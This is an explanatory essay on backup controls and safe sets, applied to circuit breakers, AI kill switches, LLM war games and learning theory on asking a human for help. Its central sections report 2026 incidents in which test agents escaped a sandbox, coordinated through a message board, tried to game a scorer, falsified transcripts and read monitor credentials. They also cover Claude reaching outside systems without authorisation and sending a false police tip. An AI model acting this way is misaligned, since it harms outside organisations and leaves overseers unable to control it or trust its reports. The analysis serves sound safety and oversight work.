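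The US halts of March 2020, at the start of the COVID-19 pandemic, are a useful comparison. The US rule stops trading for 15 minutes when the S&P 500 index falls by 7%, stops it again at 13%, and closes the market for the day only at 20%. The index reached the 7% threshold on 9, 12, 16 and 18 March but never reached 13%. It came closest on 16 March, when it closed about 12% down.

So a halt does not always start a run to the next threshold. The US thresholds were six percentage points apart instead of two, and the second would have brought only another short pause. In the model, both differences reduce the incentive to sell. But the comparison cannot isolate the effect of the thresholds, because US traders had known about halts for decades and the pandemic gave everyone an obvious reason to sell. It also does not rule out that traders sold more because the 7% halt was near. Hui Chen, who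 co-wrote *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers*, asked in an MIT Sloan article whether it had been necessary to pause the market so often during such a shock.

The evidence makes a magnet effect in China plausible, especially between the two thresholds, but it does not show how much of the fall the rule caused.

### When the switching rule changes the dynamics

In the braking example, switching to the backup earlier is always the cautious choice, because the obstacle does not move toward the car when the car is about to brake. Shareholders, however, react to an approaching halt by selling sooner, so a regulator that lowers the threshold from 7% to 5% to be safe may bring forward the sales it wanted to prevent.

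The safety proof assumes that engineers can first describe the possible disturbances D, then work out the safe set S, and then decide when to switch. In a market, D includes traders' reactions, which depend on the switching rule. The regulator therefore needs to know S to choose a threshold, but choosing the threshold changes S. S also depends on what traders expect each other to do, as in the example where p starts at 8%, so a halt could still work in one market but not in another with identical prices.

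If D included every conceivable reaction, the safe set would be empty, so the regulator has to find a rule that still works once everyone has adjusted to it. In the model, the regulator can do this by making halts less harmful, for instance by shortening them, or by leaving more room before the next threshold.

The same problem can affect a backup for a single AI agent. Suppose a company lets an agent pay its suppliers, and freezes all payments if the company's cash falls below $1 million. Suppliers who learn of the rule will want their money before the freeze, and if they all demand it at once, they will cause the freeze. Neither the agent nor the suppliers have to be capable or uncooperative for this to happen.

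### Halts and kill switches for AI traders

In the June 2026 speech *Agents of change*, Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank of England, said that trading firms still used autonomous AI mostly for lower-risk tasks such as research, but that this could change quickly. Breeden warned that AI agents could amplify volatility if they respond in similar ways to the same events. The Bank is working with Germany's central bank and the Bank for International Settlements to simulate such herding. Breeden suggested that this work could explore whether markets need something like a circuit breaker or kill switch for faulty AI models.

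Speed is one difficulty. According to the Bank of England's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026) for February, members of this advisory group from finance, technology and universities said that AI agents may shorten decision times in ways that strain kill switches and circuit breakers. Some also asked whether AI posed any new problem compared with older trading algorithms. Danielsson and Uthemann (2024), in *Artificial intelligence and financial crises*, argue from a game-theoretic model that AI makes crises faster and more severe, partly because AI systems use the same data. If trading agents can estimate the chance of a halt and act on it within milliseconds, shareholders' rush to sell could be over before a person notices it.

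Switching the AI off may also do harm, because a kill switch removes a system that other services may need, whereas a trading halt leaves the traders' computers running. Members of the Bank of England's group gave the example of a kill switch that also blocks payments across the financial system. Jon Danielsson, an economist at the London School of Economics, similarly says in the presentation *AI and financial stability* (2025) that shutting AI down might cause more disruption where a system depends on it to function. Refusal is then no longer a valid backup, for the same reason as in the moving car.

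Limits on each trader avoid some of these problems. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (2026) examined 15 academic trading agents built on language models, and the published code for seven of them. None of the papers described a halt that bypasses the language model, and none of the code enforced a loss limit outside it. In a simulated market, a few hundred agents that copied the decisions of three language models caused and worsened flash crashes. The exchange's pause missed these crashes, but hard limits and a fast control path outside the model stopped them.

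The agents were research prototypes and the market was simulated, so the result is only weak evidence of how likely such a crash is in practice. It does support placing controls outside the model, such as the order limits that could have protected Knight Capital. But firm-level limits can interact. If many agents have to sell when their losses reach the same level, the first forced sales can push the others over their limits.

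### Standing down in a military crisis

In a military crisis, the obvious backup action is to stand down. Whether this is safe depends on what the other side does next. Several studies in 2026 used language models to simulate such crises.

Kenneth Payne of King's College London had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two nuclear powers in 21 games. Both sides chose actions at the same time, from a list that ran from surrender to all-out nuclear war. In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Payne reports that no model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession. The mildest action any of them took was to return to the starting position, which made up 6.9% of choices.

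GPT-5.2 came closest to a policy of standing down. In games without a deadline, it usually announced restraint and then showed it. The other models learned that they could safely escalate against it, and it lost all four games against them. When it played a copy of itself, the game lasted the full 40 turns, whereas two copies of Claude reached a decisive result in seven. The same backup action can therefore lead to different outcomes depending on the opponent and what it has learned to expect.

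Threats were not a reliable alternative. Opponents de-escalated after only 25% of the 268 nuclear-level actions, which included signals and threats as well as attacks. Deadlines also changed GPT-5.2's behaviour. It won six of its eight deadline games against the other models, sometimes with a sudden nuclear escalation after a long period of restraint. An opponent that had assumed the restraint would continue would have been badly wrong in those games.

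These results come from a small number of games with models that developers have since replaced. The deadlines were part of particular scenarios, so Payne could not fully separate the effect of time pressure from that of the rest of the scenario. Winning is also a poor measure of safety, because a country that gives up territory and avoids a nuclear war loses the game but may stay out of the failure set.

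*Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (2026) tests the effect of a known ending in a much simpler game. In each round, models choose to attack or do nothing, and any attack ends the game. When the models knew which round would be the last, or when there were more players, a larger share of conflicts involved several players attacking at once. When the models could communicate, they made fewer mutual first strikes, but the remaining wars were more often started by one side. As with the trading halts, an announced stopping point changed what players did before they reached it.

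It may also be hard to predict how an AI adviser would respond to a decision to stand down. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on multiple-choice questions about nuclear policy, with each question asked five times. In the crisis scenarios, models recommended threatening or using nuclear weapons in 8% to 23% of their answers, depending on the model. A model gave the same answer all five times on only 43% of the crisis questions. The questions did not include an opponent's reply, so they measure only the first move. If the first move varies from run to run, a backup that relies on a particular response from the other side needs a wide margin for error.

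## Test agents that affected outside systems in 2026

AI companies test risky agents in a sandbox, a computing environment cut off from the internet and from the company's other systems. If an agent can't affect anything outside the sandbox, every state inside it is safe, and the only backup the company needs is a way to end the test. The company doesn't have to predict how the agent will react, unlike a regulator, who must predict how traders will react. In 2026, however, agents from OpenAI and Anthropic affected outside organisations during tests. Some got out of a sandbox, and others were working on the live internet without one.

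### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) uses about 1,300 transcripts and a copy of the messages the agents exchanged to reconstruct what they did. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, an independent organisation that tests AI models, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, an AI safety group. Their investigation did not cover how OpenAI detected and stopped the agents, so most of the evidence about that comes from OpenAI's own technical report.

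The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can break into a program through one specified flaw. OpenAI intended each agent to work alone and offline. It had turned off the safeguards that stop its public models from carrying out cyberattacks, because those safeguards would have hidden what the models could do. Safety therefore depended on isolating the agents, and the only deliberate opening was an internal service from which they could install software.

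About 95% of the agents involved were copies of an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a public model. Many had impossible tasks. OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and that these made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed. Stuck agents looked for ways to cheat and discovered that they could leave messages for one another through the shared service. Roughly 1,200 agents used this message board, sending more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week, and about 700 later joined the attack.

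Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the test's automated scorer worked. The agents could already work out the answers, but they expected the scorer to read their transcripts and disqualify them for cheating. OpenAI ran no such check, so the agents could have submitted the answers and passed. As with the trading halts, the expectation of a rule changed behaviour, although in this case the rule did not exist. OpenAI's report puts more weight on a search for solutions. If Wijk and colleagues are right, better protection for the answers would not have stopped the agents, because they already had them.

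### Alerts that came in time

OpenAI had several warnings before the break-in.

| Date (UTC) | What the agents did | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| 26 May | Reached the internet during training | An internal OpenAI team noticed some of this at about the same time |
| 27 June | Probed OpenAI's research network | Staff traced an alert to ExploitGym and advised that the run did not have to stop |
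| 4–5 July | Overloaded the shared service, which they already controlled | OpenAI discovered the takeover, rebuilt the service and paused some tests |
| 7–8 July | Reached the internet again | OpenAI had restarted its cyber tests on 7 July |
| 11 July | Read private Hugging Face data, then ran commands on its servers | – |
| 13 July | Lost access to Hugging Face | Hugging Face shut them out |
| 19 July | Took over more of OpenAI's own systems | An alert came at 12:03, and staff began stopping the tests at 17:37 |
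| 20 July | – | OpenAI connected its agents to the break-in |

The point of no return depends on which harm is in the failure set. If the failure is an agent reaching the internet, it had already happened in May. If it is an agent reading Hugging Face's private data, it happened at 04:38 on 11 July. On 19 July, OpenAI took about five and a half hours after an alert to make the first stop. At that speed, preventing the second failure would have required an alert by about 23:00 on 10 July. The alerts of 27 June and 5 July both came before then, two weeks and six days before the break-in.

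The monitor detected serious trouble early enough, but the switching rule was weak. In June, the staff who handled the alert knew that agents were using the shared service as a message board but let the run continue. OpenAI writes that the significance of these messages was not apparent to the leaders responsible for incident response. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) calls this a failure to act on several warnings.

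OpenAI used its backup on 5 July and handed control back two days later. Handing control back is safe in a Simplex system because the monitor still checks every action after the task policy returns. OpenAI had fixed the weakness it knew about but had no reliable check for the next one, and agents reached the internet again just after midnight on 8 July. Rebuilding the service had erased the old messages but not what the research model had learned. The model had trained while agents were already leaving each other messages, and its copies soon set up a new board.

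Hugging Face shut the agents out six days before the alert that led OpenAI to stop them. On 17 July, after Hugging Face had announced the break-in, OpenAI contacted it as a customer to ask whether the incident had affected OpenAI's data. The attack also ended partly by luck, because a large share of the agents, including all the main coordinators, stopped running at about 01:30 on 12 July for reasons Wijk and colleagues could not establish.

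OpenAI has since expanded a monitor that reads agents' written reasoning. OpenAI says this monitor would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. That is plausible because the agents wrote openly about cheating, but OpenAI made the estimate when it already knew what to look for, and the alert would have helped only if someone had acted on it.

Wijk and colleagues found that agents had falsified actions or results in about 7% of the transcripts. OpenAI reports that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors see, which is hard to reconcile with false entries in the transcripts it gave the investigators. The falsifications the investigators found were small tests and easy to spot, but more careful ones could have escaped notice, so monitoring such agents requires a record that the agents cannot write to.

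### What stopping achieved

Cutting off the agents' access worked immediately. When Hugging Face revoked their credentials, some noted that their access had ended and decided to wait. A change that agents had proposed to Hugging Face's code never took effect. OpenAI staff ended the tests, deleted 22 administrator accounts that agents had created, and began rebuilding the compromised systems.

But the agents had already run commands on 41 Hugging Face servers and downloaded four private collections of source code. New passwords and keys prevent further access, but intruders still have the information they have already read. Unlike the victim of a human intruder, OpenAI could shut down the agents that had seen the data and lock away the model behind most of them. This took time, and staff found and shut down one more version of the model on 29 July, ten days after the alert. Shutting down the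 agents and the model also could not remove any copies that outsiders might have made, since agents had placed some of the private material, part of it encrypted, in public storage.

Because the stop on 19 July was slow, agents had time between the alert and the first stop to read 956 secrets stored in OpenAI's systems, including credentials for its security monitoring tool. OpenAI does not report that the agents used these credentials against the monitor. Still, an agent that holds a monitor's credentials may be able to interfere with it, and lasting authority then depends on the agent not trying to interfere.

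Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) concluded that AI companies could no longer guarantee that their agents would stay inside test environments. Other organisations now have reason to worry about being affected by tests they never agreed to take part in.

### Safe sets for groups of agents

Suppose engineers have found a safe set for one isolated agent. If each agent's next state depends only on its own state and action, they can run ten thousand copies, and the whole test is safe as long as each copy stays in its own safe set. Once the agents can exchange messages, an agent's next state also depends on what the others have discovered. The other agents are then part of the disturbance d in the proof, but the set D that the engineers used did not include them.

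A simple calculation shows how much this can matter. Suppose an escape requires three separate discoveries, and each agent has a 1-in-1,000 chance of making each one. A single agent makes all three with probability one in a billion. If 10,000 agents work separately, the chance that any of them escapes is about 1 in 100,000. If they share discoveries, it is enough that somebody makes each one, and the probability is

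(1 − 0.999¹⁰'⁰⁰⁰)³ ≈ 0.9999

In this calculation, allowing the same agents to communicate changes their outcome from almost certain failure to almost certain success. The calculation assumes that their discoveries are independent, but copies of one model probably search in similar places, so the real effect could be much smaller.

Agents also shared information quickly in the actual incident, posting credentials from Hugging Face's systems to the message board 26 minutes after the first private data came back. Over 90% of the 533 agents active on the board during the attack joined in. They recognised that the attack was unethical and outside their task, but expected it to help with cheating and were inclined to help their peers. Engineers therefore can't assume that each agent's chance of refusing is independent of what the others do.

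A group of agents can also continue after its original members have stopped. The agent that started the main message board passed its notes to a newer copy with a larger budget, which then directed hundreds of other agents. On 19 July, agents based on a different model used material that earlier agents had left to regain control of OpenAI's shared service. Stopping every agent does not return the system to a safe state if the next agents can continue their work, so the state x has to include everything that agents can leave in shared storage.

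Some agents ran experiments that were likely to ruin their own tasks, because the results would help other agents. Many of the agents that did this thought they had already disqualified themselves. A monitor that assumes each agent protects its own score would mispredict their behaviour.

Engineers could instead define a safe set for the whole group, but the number of combinations grows very quickly: ten agents with only ten possible states each have ten billion joint states. Limits on totals, such as the limit on a broker's combined orders, are easier to enforce. A limit on total requests to the shared service might have prevented the overload on 4 July, but it would not stop agents from sharing a dangerous discovery in a few short messages. Preventing that requires keeping the agents truly separate, which conflicts with the demand for agents that work in teams. OpenAI trains its models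 to collaborate, and thinks this training taught them to look for unofficial ways to do it.

It is unclear how much working as a group helped the agents. Wijk and colleagues believe the group reached several milestones that no single agent of similar ability could have reached, but say some of the coordination may have been a distraction. The group never found a general way to fool the scorer. The investigators also had to rely heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse the transcripts, even though copies of that model had taken part in the attack.

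A single agent can also cause harm outside a test. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. Each involved a single copy of Claude. An outside partner had built the tests and told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the real internet.

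### A false tip to the police

On 9 October 2026, Anthropic reported milder incidents in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*. Claude had run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form, reached data that required a fee or access token, and got around limits on its own browsing tool. Some of the websites involved belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic judged that the real-world impact was minimal.

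On 18 July, Claude Haiku 4.5 was inventing example tasks for randomly selected web pages and carrying them out. One page belonged to a Philadelphia police site that collects tips about unsolved murders. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that Claude filled out the page's form to say it might have information about a case, and submitted it.

Claude was using live websites, so the test was not isolated. The intended safe set was presumably everything Claude could do there without affecting anyone, such as reading a page or filling in a form without sending it. Refusal was a perfect backup until Claude clicked submit, which could not be undone, because an unsent form does nothing. A monitor that saw the page and the proposed click would have had enough information to object. But Claude's own judgement failed to prevent the click, and it went through.

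The police learned of the tip when Anthropic notified them on 7 October, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026). Claude had sent it 81 days earlier. The police then found the tip in the site's records, marked as spam, and confirmed that it had never reached investigators. Anthropic's late warning did little harm, but only because investigators never received the tip. If detectives had followed it up, a correction after 81 days would have come too late to prevent wasted work or false hope for a family.

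Other incidents took even longer to find. One of the four cases of unauthorised access happened in January 2026, but Anthropic didn't discover it until August. Its first search, of about 141,000 transcripts, found three cases but missed a set of tests that also had internet access. After finding the fourth case, Anthropic widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and used an initial scan to select 9.2 million for closer review. The wider search found the same four cases and nothing else as serious. Developers can use such a search to learn how common a failure is and whom to warn, but it comes far too late to trigger a backup.

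### Repairing the backup or removing the need for it

OpenAI's most important repair is a new switching rule. Its reasoning monitor is meant to notify staff within 30 minutes of concerning activity, and the most severe alerts page them at any hour. If staff cannot establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. This rule would probably have ended the June run, because staff would have needed a reason to continue it rather than a reason to stop it. OpenAI is also building tools to stop all tests of a given kind at once, and to end tests if nobody answers an alert.

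An hour is much better than five and a half, but it would still have been too long on 11 July, when agents shared stolen credentials within 26 minutes. Preventing a leak requires a check before each action. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes one the company introduced in August. When a classifier detects an attempt to escape a test environment or unexpected internet access, it blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. This is close to the original Simplex design, and ending the task is a valid backup because nobody depends on a test being finished. However, the classifier would probably not have prevented the false tip, since Claude was on the internet as planned and used a public form in the ordinary way.

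Other changes reduce the need for a backup. OpenAI removed the shared service from this research environment and is adding two independent layers of network isolation. It is also changing its training to discourage cheating and unauthorised access. In a new test, models were over 100 times less likely to attack the surrounding infrastructure when they ran with the instructions and software that OpenAI uses in its products.

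That is a large improvement, but more agents could cancel it out. In the example with three discoveries, if each discovery becomes 100 times less likely, the risk of an escape among 10,000 agents that share what they find drops from near certainty to about 1 in 1,200. With a million agents, an escape is nearly certain again. Researchers also told Axios that better security controls alone would not prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable.

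Anthropic also changed its training to make Claude less likely to work around restrictions when it cannot complete a task. Telling the agent more about its situation may not be enough. When Anthropic edited the transcript of one earlier incident to make it clearer that the target was real, Claude Mythos 5 still took offensive actions, though it acknowledged a greater possibility of real harm. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that Anthropic also paused some training after the summer's incidents, and that teams it had reassigned had to meet security criteria before returning to their usual work.

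In October, Anthropic suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, had already stopped enabling internet access by default in its cyber tests. In one of those tests, Claude Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

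For these tests, cutting the internet connection is better than repairing the backup, because an agent that cannot reach a police website cannot send it a tip. But the connection has to actually be off. OpenAI's agents were supposed to be offline, and so was Claude in the four earlier incidents. The suspension also does not cover Anthropic's internal use of Claude or its customers' agents, many of which need the live web. If Anthropic never tests agents on the live web, it will learn how they behave there only after people have started to rely on them.

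## Asking a human for help when no safe set is known

An agent on the live internet will meet situations that nobody tested, and it may not know which of its actions are irreversible. Trying them to find out is unsafe, but the agent can ask a person and then do what that person would do. The person serves as the backup controller, and the monitor checks whether the situation is unfamiliar.

*When to Ask for Help* (Xie, Tajwar and colleagues, 2022) presents an algorithm that learns to recognise and avoid irreversible states, such as one where a robot arm has pushed an object off a table. If the agent enters one anyway, it asks for help. This works when a person can put the object back. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) studies the harder case where nobody can repair the damage, so the agent has to ask before its first serious mistake.

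### Why the chances multiply

In their model, the agent sees a situation x in each round and either chooses an action y or asks a mentor, who shows what they would do in that situation. Let μ(x, y) be the chance that the action avoids catastrophe in that round, given that none has happened yet. A catastrophe is any irreparable harm, including a car crash or a serious medical error. The agent's chance of getting through all T rounds is the product

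μ₁(x₁, y₁) × μ₂(x₂, y₂) × … × μ_T(x_T, y_T)

The rounds do not have to be independent, because each factor already assumes that the earlier rounds went well.

A small risk in every round lowers the product of the per-round survival chances much more than it lowers their average. An agent with a 1-in-1,000 risk of catastrophe per round is 99.9% safe on average, but its chance of surviving 1,000 rounds is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%. Its chance of surviving 10,000 rounds is about 1 in 22,000.

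Most theories of learning add up results instead, and count an agent as successful if its average mistake rate falls to zero. An agent that makes √T mistakes in T rounds meets this standard. Suppose each mistake has a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe. In 10,000 rounds the agent makes 100 mistakes and has a 37% chance of surviving. In a million rounds its mistake rate is ten times lower, but it makes 1,000 mistakes and almost certainly doesn't survive.

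Plaut and colleagues therefore set a stricter goal, which is for total regret to approach zero as the number of rounds, T, grows. They define regret as the mentor's chance of surviving all T rounds minus the agent's. They also want the share of rounds in which the agent asks for help to approach zero, which rules out an agent that asks every time. The agent never sees the risks μ. In real life, people find out whether a catastrophe happened, but not how likely it was.

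Regret measures the agent's performance relative to its mentor's. If the mentor's actions carry a 1-in-1,000 risk in each round, an agent that copies them exactly has zero regret but only a 37% chance of surviving 1,000 rounds.

### When lessons carry over

An agent that asks less and less has to reuse old answers in new situations. The theorems assume that this works when the situations are similar, an assumption called local generalization. Let m(x) be the mentor's action in situation x. Then for some constant L,

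|μ(x, m(x)) − μ(x, m(x′))| ≤ L × (distance between x and x′)

If the agent is in x and copies what the mentor did in x′, the added risk is at most L times the distance between x and x′. For example, if L is 1 and the distance is 0.01, copying adds at most one percentage point of risk.

Some assumption like this is necessary. Without it, any departure from the mentor's action could be fatal, so the agent would have to match the mentor in every round. Plaut and colleagues prove that the agent can't do this without constantly asking for help, even with some simple kinds of mentor.

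### Why similarity is not enough

Local generalization alone doesn't protect the agent either. If the share of rounds in which an agent asks for help falls to zero as runs get longer, then for any long enough run there is a world where the mentor is perfectly safe but the agent almost certainly causes a catastrophe.

The proof constructs such a world. Each situation is a random number between 0 and 1, and there are two possible actions. The proof divides this range into f equal sections and tosses a coin for each one to decide which action is safe there. The safe action has no risk, while the risk of the other rises from zero at the edges of the section to L/(2f) in the middle. Because the risk changes gradually, local generalization holds. But both actions are safe at the edges, so the agent cannot use an answer in one section to predict the next, and it can only guess in sections where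 it has not asked.

Suppose L is 1, there are 10,000 sections, and the agent asks 100 questions in a million rounds. The agent has no information about at least 9,900 of the sections, and in those it guesses wrong about half the time. It therefore takes about 495,000 wrong actions, each with an average risk of 1 in 40,000. Its chance of survival is roughly e^(−12.4), or 4 in a million, although no single action had a risk above 1 in 20,000.

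The number of sections must be between the number of questions (100) and the number of rounds (one million). With only 100 sections, the agent could ask once in each. With a million, the wrong actions would be so mild that an agent that always guessed wrong would still survive about 78% of the time. The proof uses the geometric mean, which is 10,000 here.

This is a worst case, and most workplaces are more predictable than coin tosses. But the result means that an agent can't justifiably stop asking for help just because situations resemble one another. The mentor's answers must also follow a pattern that the agent can learn.

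### When an agent can safely ask less

The positive theorem adds that pattern. It assumes that

- local generalization holds,
- the mentor follows one fixed policy and answers every question before the agent acts,
- the agent knows a class of policies that includes the mentor's,
- the agent can measure how far a situation is from those it has asked about, and
- the class of policies is simple enough to learn.

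One way to meet the last requirement is a finite Littlestone dimension, which is the number of mistakes that an opponent who picks every situation can force on the best possible learner. The other is a finite VC dimension, provided that an opponent can only choose a fairly spread-out distribution of situations rather than exact situations. The VC dimension is the largest number of situations for which the class allows every combination of answers. For example, rules of the form "approve payments below some amount" have a VC dimension of 1, because no such rule can approve the larger of two payments and reject the smaller.

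The algorithm keeps a weight for each candidate policy. In randomly chosen rounds, it asks the mentor what to do and lowers the weight of every policy that would have chosen a different action. In the other rounds, it picks a policy at random according to the weights. The agent takes the action that policy proposes if the mentor has chosen the same action in a recorded situation within distance r of the current one, and otherwise asks the mentor.

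The proof then bounds how often the agent is wrong and how much each mistake costs. Let M be the number of rounds in which the proposed action differs from the mentor's. The agent acts on its own only if the mentor did the same thing within a distance r, so each mistake adds at most Lr to the risk, and

regret ≤ L × r × M

M stays small because of a standard result about weighted policies. If n numbers describe each situation, the algorithm can shrink r in proportion to T^(−2/(2n+1)) while M grows roughly as T^(1/(2n+1)), so their product goes to zero as T grows. Questions about unfamiliar situations also become rarer, because only a limited number of points can fit in a bounded space at least r apart.

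The Simplex proof relies on a safe set that engineers supply in advance. This guarantee relies instead on situations the agent collects, in which it knows the mentor's answer. The agent trusts each answer within a small distance of the situation it applies to.

### Doing useful work when actions are irreversible

The 2024 theorem covers only the avoidance of catastrophe. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) also considers whether the agent does useful work, in settings where one action can put some states out of reach forever. Its simplest example is a choice between two unlabelled actions, one leading to Heaven, where rewards are high forever, and the other to Hell, where they are low forever. Without help, an agent can't tell which is which, so no algorithm can guarantee a good result.

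Some earlier guarantees compare the agent only with the best it could still do from its current state, so an agent in Hell counts as optimal. Plaut and colleagues instead compare it with a mentor who starts where the agent started and makes their own choices. An agent in Hell then scores badly if the mentor goes to Heaven.

The proof starts with an ordinary learning algorithm that receives the right answer after every round. The researchers convert it into one that receives an answer only when it asks, which it does in randomly chosen rounds, and then add the check for unfamiliar situations. The last step shows, without changing the algorithm, that any agent that avoids catastrophe in the required sense also earns nearly as much as the mentor. If copying an old answer barely changes the odds of reaching each next state, the agent and the mentor will pass through similar states and collect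 similar rewards. The agent's average shortfall and its rate of asking both approach zero.

In the 2025 theorem, the guaranteed rate of asking for help falls very slowly, roughly as T^(−1/(2n+2)), where T is the number of rounds and n is how many numbers describe each situation. With n = 1, a tenfold drop takes 10,000 times as many rounds. With n = 10, it takes 10²² times as many, which at one decision a second would take longer than the age of the universe. Plaut and colleagues call their bounds barely sublinear and say the algorithm is not ready for practical use. They expect that starting with a set of past examples would help a great deal.

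### Two databases that look alike

Local generalization is plausible for many physical quantities. For example, a 3-millimetre spot and a 3.1-millimetre spot on an X-ray usually carry about the same risk of cancer. It is less plausible for software, where a tiny difference can completely change what an action does.

Suppose an agent is deleting old test databases. It asks an engineer about orders_test_1 and orders_test_2, and the engineer says to delete both. The agent then reaches orders_test_3, which has nearly the same name, size and age. But during an outage last week, a colleague connected the company's live checkout page to orders_test_3. Because the database looks like the first two, the agent applies the engineer's earlier answer and deletes customers' orders.

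If the last two databases are 0.01 apart and the chance of avoiding catastrophe drops from 1 to 0 between them, L must be at least 100. To keep the added risk of one mistake below 1%, the agent would have to ask about any database more than 0.0001 away from a known one, which in practice means every database.

Plaut and colleagues answer this kind of objection with the X-ray example. If the risk jumps at 3 millimetres, a good description of the two spots should treat them as far apart. The agent doesn't need to construct that description itself, as long as it can tell when a situation is unfamiliar. The theorem then still holds, but the database may not be protected. A description that listed every service using each database would make orders_test_3 stand out, but someone has to think to include that fact, and countless other facts about a company's software might matter too. The researchers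 acknowledge that detecting unfamiliar situations perfectly is an unsolved problem.

The database is invented, but real agents make similar mistakes. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a user who told the company's coding agent to "cancel my job". The agent tried to delete the job with the most similar name, which might have belonged to someone else. The article also introduces a check in which a separate model reviews risky actions before they run. In a test on 52 real cases where the agent had done more than the user allowed, the check missed 17%. In the missed cases, the model usually identified the danger but wrongly treated the action as approved, for example because the user had approved a similar one earlier.

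### How people answer

The theorems also assume a mentor who reliably gives a good answer. Coding agents already ask people to approve commands, so there is evidence about how real mentors behave as well as how often they would be asked.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through a coding session, the researchers replaced one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected it. Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. An automated check blocked 89% of the same commands, regardless of session length. Testers caught only six commands that the check would have allowed, so using both would have raised the share stopped from 89.0% to 89.6%.

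The testers were not working on their own code and had little to lose, so they may have been less careful than an engineer protecting a real system. Anthropic also published the result to explain why it was making the automated check the default. But its usage data are consistent with the result. Users approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans Claude presents. Most of the approved commands are probably harmless, but people also seem to think harder about a whole plan than about one command in a long series.

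Many users stop answering individual prompts. According to a summary of Anthropic's figures by CFA UK, a professional body for investment analysts, new users let Claude Code approve everything in roughly 20% of sessions, and experienced users do so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, so they are still supervising it, but an interruption can come after an irreversible step.

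*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) studied 113 people outside the software industry as they supervised an agent through a simulated day of emails, travel and purchases. Seven of the agent's 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading private messages or buying a lounge pass. One group reviewed every action, and a second reviewed only those a model had flagged. The third wrote rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data.

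| Who decides | Participants | Average number of prompts | Unrequested actions that went ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| The person, for every action | 34 | 18.0 | 40% |
| The person, when a model flags an action | 44 | 10.0 | 46% |
| The person's own rules | 35 | 10.9 | 60% |

Asking people fewer questions did not improve their answers. In the second group, seven of the ten prompts concerned unrequested actions, and people still approved nearly half of them. In the third group, people chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules and then usually said yes when the agent asked. Of the 148 unrequested actions that went ahead in this group, people had approved 133 when prompted.

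Not every approval in this study was a mistake. In the group that approved every action, 88% of people let the agent call the airport to confirm a flight, which many travellers would welcome, while only 21% let it announce publicly that they were away. Excluding the airport call lowers that group's approval rate for unrequested actions from 40% to 32%. The comparison between groups is also imperfect, because Yan recruited some of the rule-writing group later. Participants in all three groups said they felt in control, so feeling in control is a poor guide to whether the backup is working.

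Part of the problem may be how the agent asks for help. In the theorems, the mentor says what they would do, whereas in a permission prompt the agent shows its own choice and invites the person to agree.

The product objective applies to the mentor as well. Suppose an agent proposes ten irreparable actions over its lifetime, and the mentor has the same independent chance of catching each one. If that chance is 89%, the mentor stops all ten only 31% of the time. To stop all ten with 90% probability, the mentor must have about a 99% chance of catching each. A mentor with a 13.6% chance of catching each action has about a 2 in a billion chance of stopping all ten.

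The algorithm may also need more attention than anyone can give. Even if a single number describes each situation, the bound in the 2025 theorem allows roughly 32,000 questions in a million rounds, ignoring constants. Anthropic's testers had become much less careful after 50 questions.

### When the agent knows more than the mentor

A mentor can know less than the agent about how to succeed, as long as it knows what is safe. Plaut and colleagues describe a 2019 result by the researcher Vanessa Kosoy, in which the agent eventually performs as well as possible even if its mentor doesn't. The mentor only has to avoid unsafe actions and have some chance of choosing the best action. The result assumes a finite number of states and of possible worlds.

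That condition is hard to meet when the danger is technical. Suppose an agent that has read a company's entire codebase proposes a change to how two databases synchronise, and the engineer on duty has never seen that code. The engineer can refuse everything they do not understand, which is safe if nothing is urgent but limits the agent to work the engineer could have checked. Or the engineer can rely on the agent's explanation, but then the agent is in effect its own mentor.

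An engineer who cannot follow the code has to judge an agent's proposal mostly by the agent's own messages. A highly capable agent could exploit this, since it can choose how to describe its proposal. To prevent this in its automated check, Anthropic removes the agent's messages from what the check reads, so that the agent cannot use them to win approval.

### Asking without a model of the world

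Asking still has a large advantage over the other backups because the agent needs no dynamics model. In the theorems, it never predicts what an action will do or observes the risks. The same run of the algorithm satisfies the guarantee for every set of risks that obeys local generalization. Nobody has to write out the failure set either, because people can recognize dangers they haven't listed. For example, most adults would object to microwaving popcorn in a metal bowl, even if they had never thought of a rule about metal bowls.

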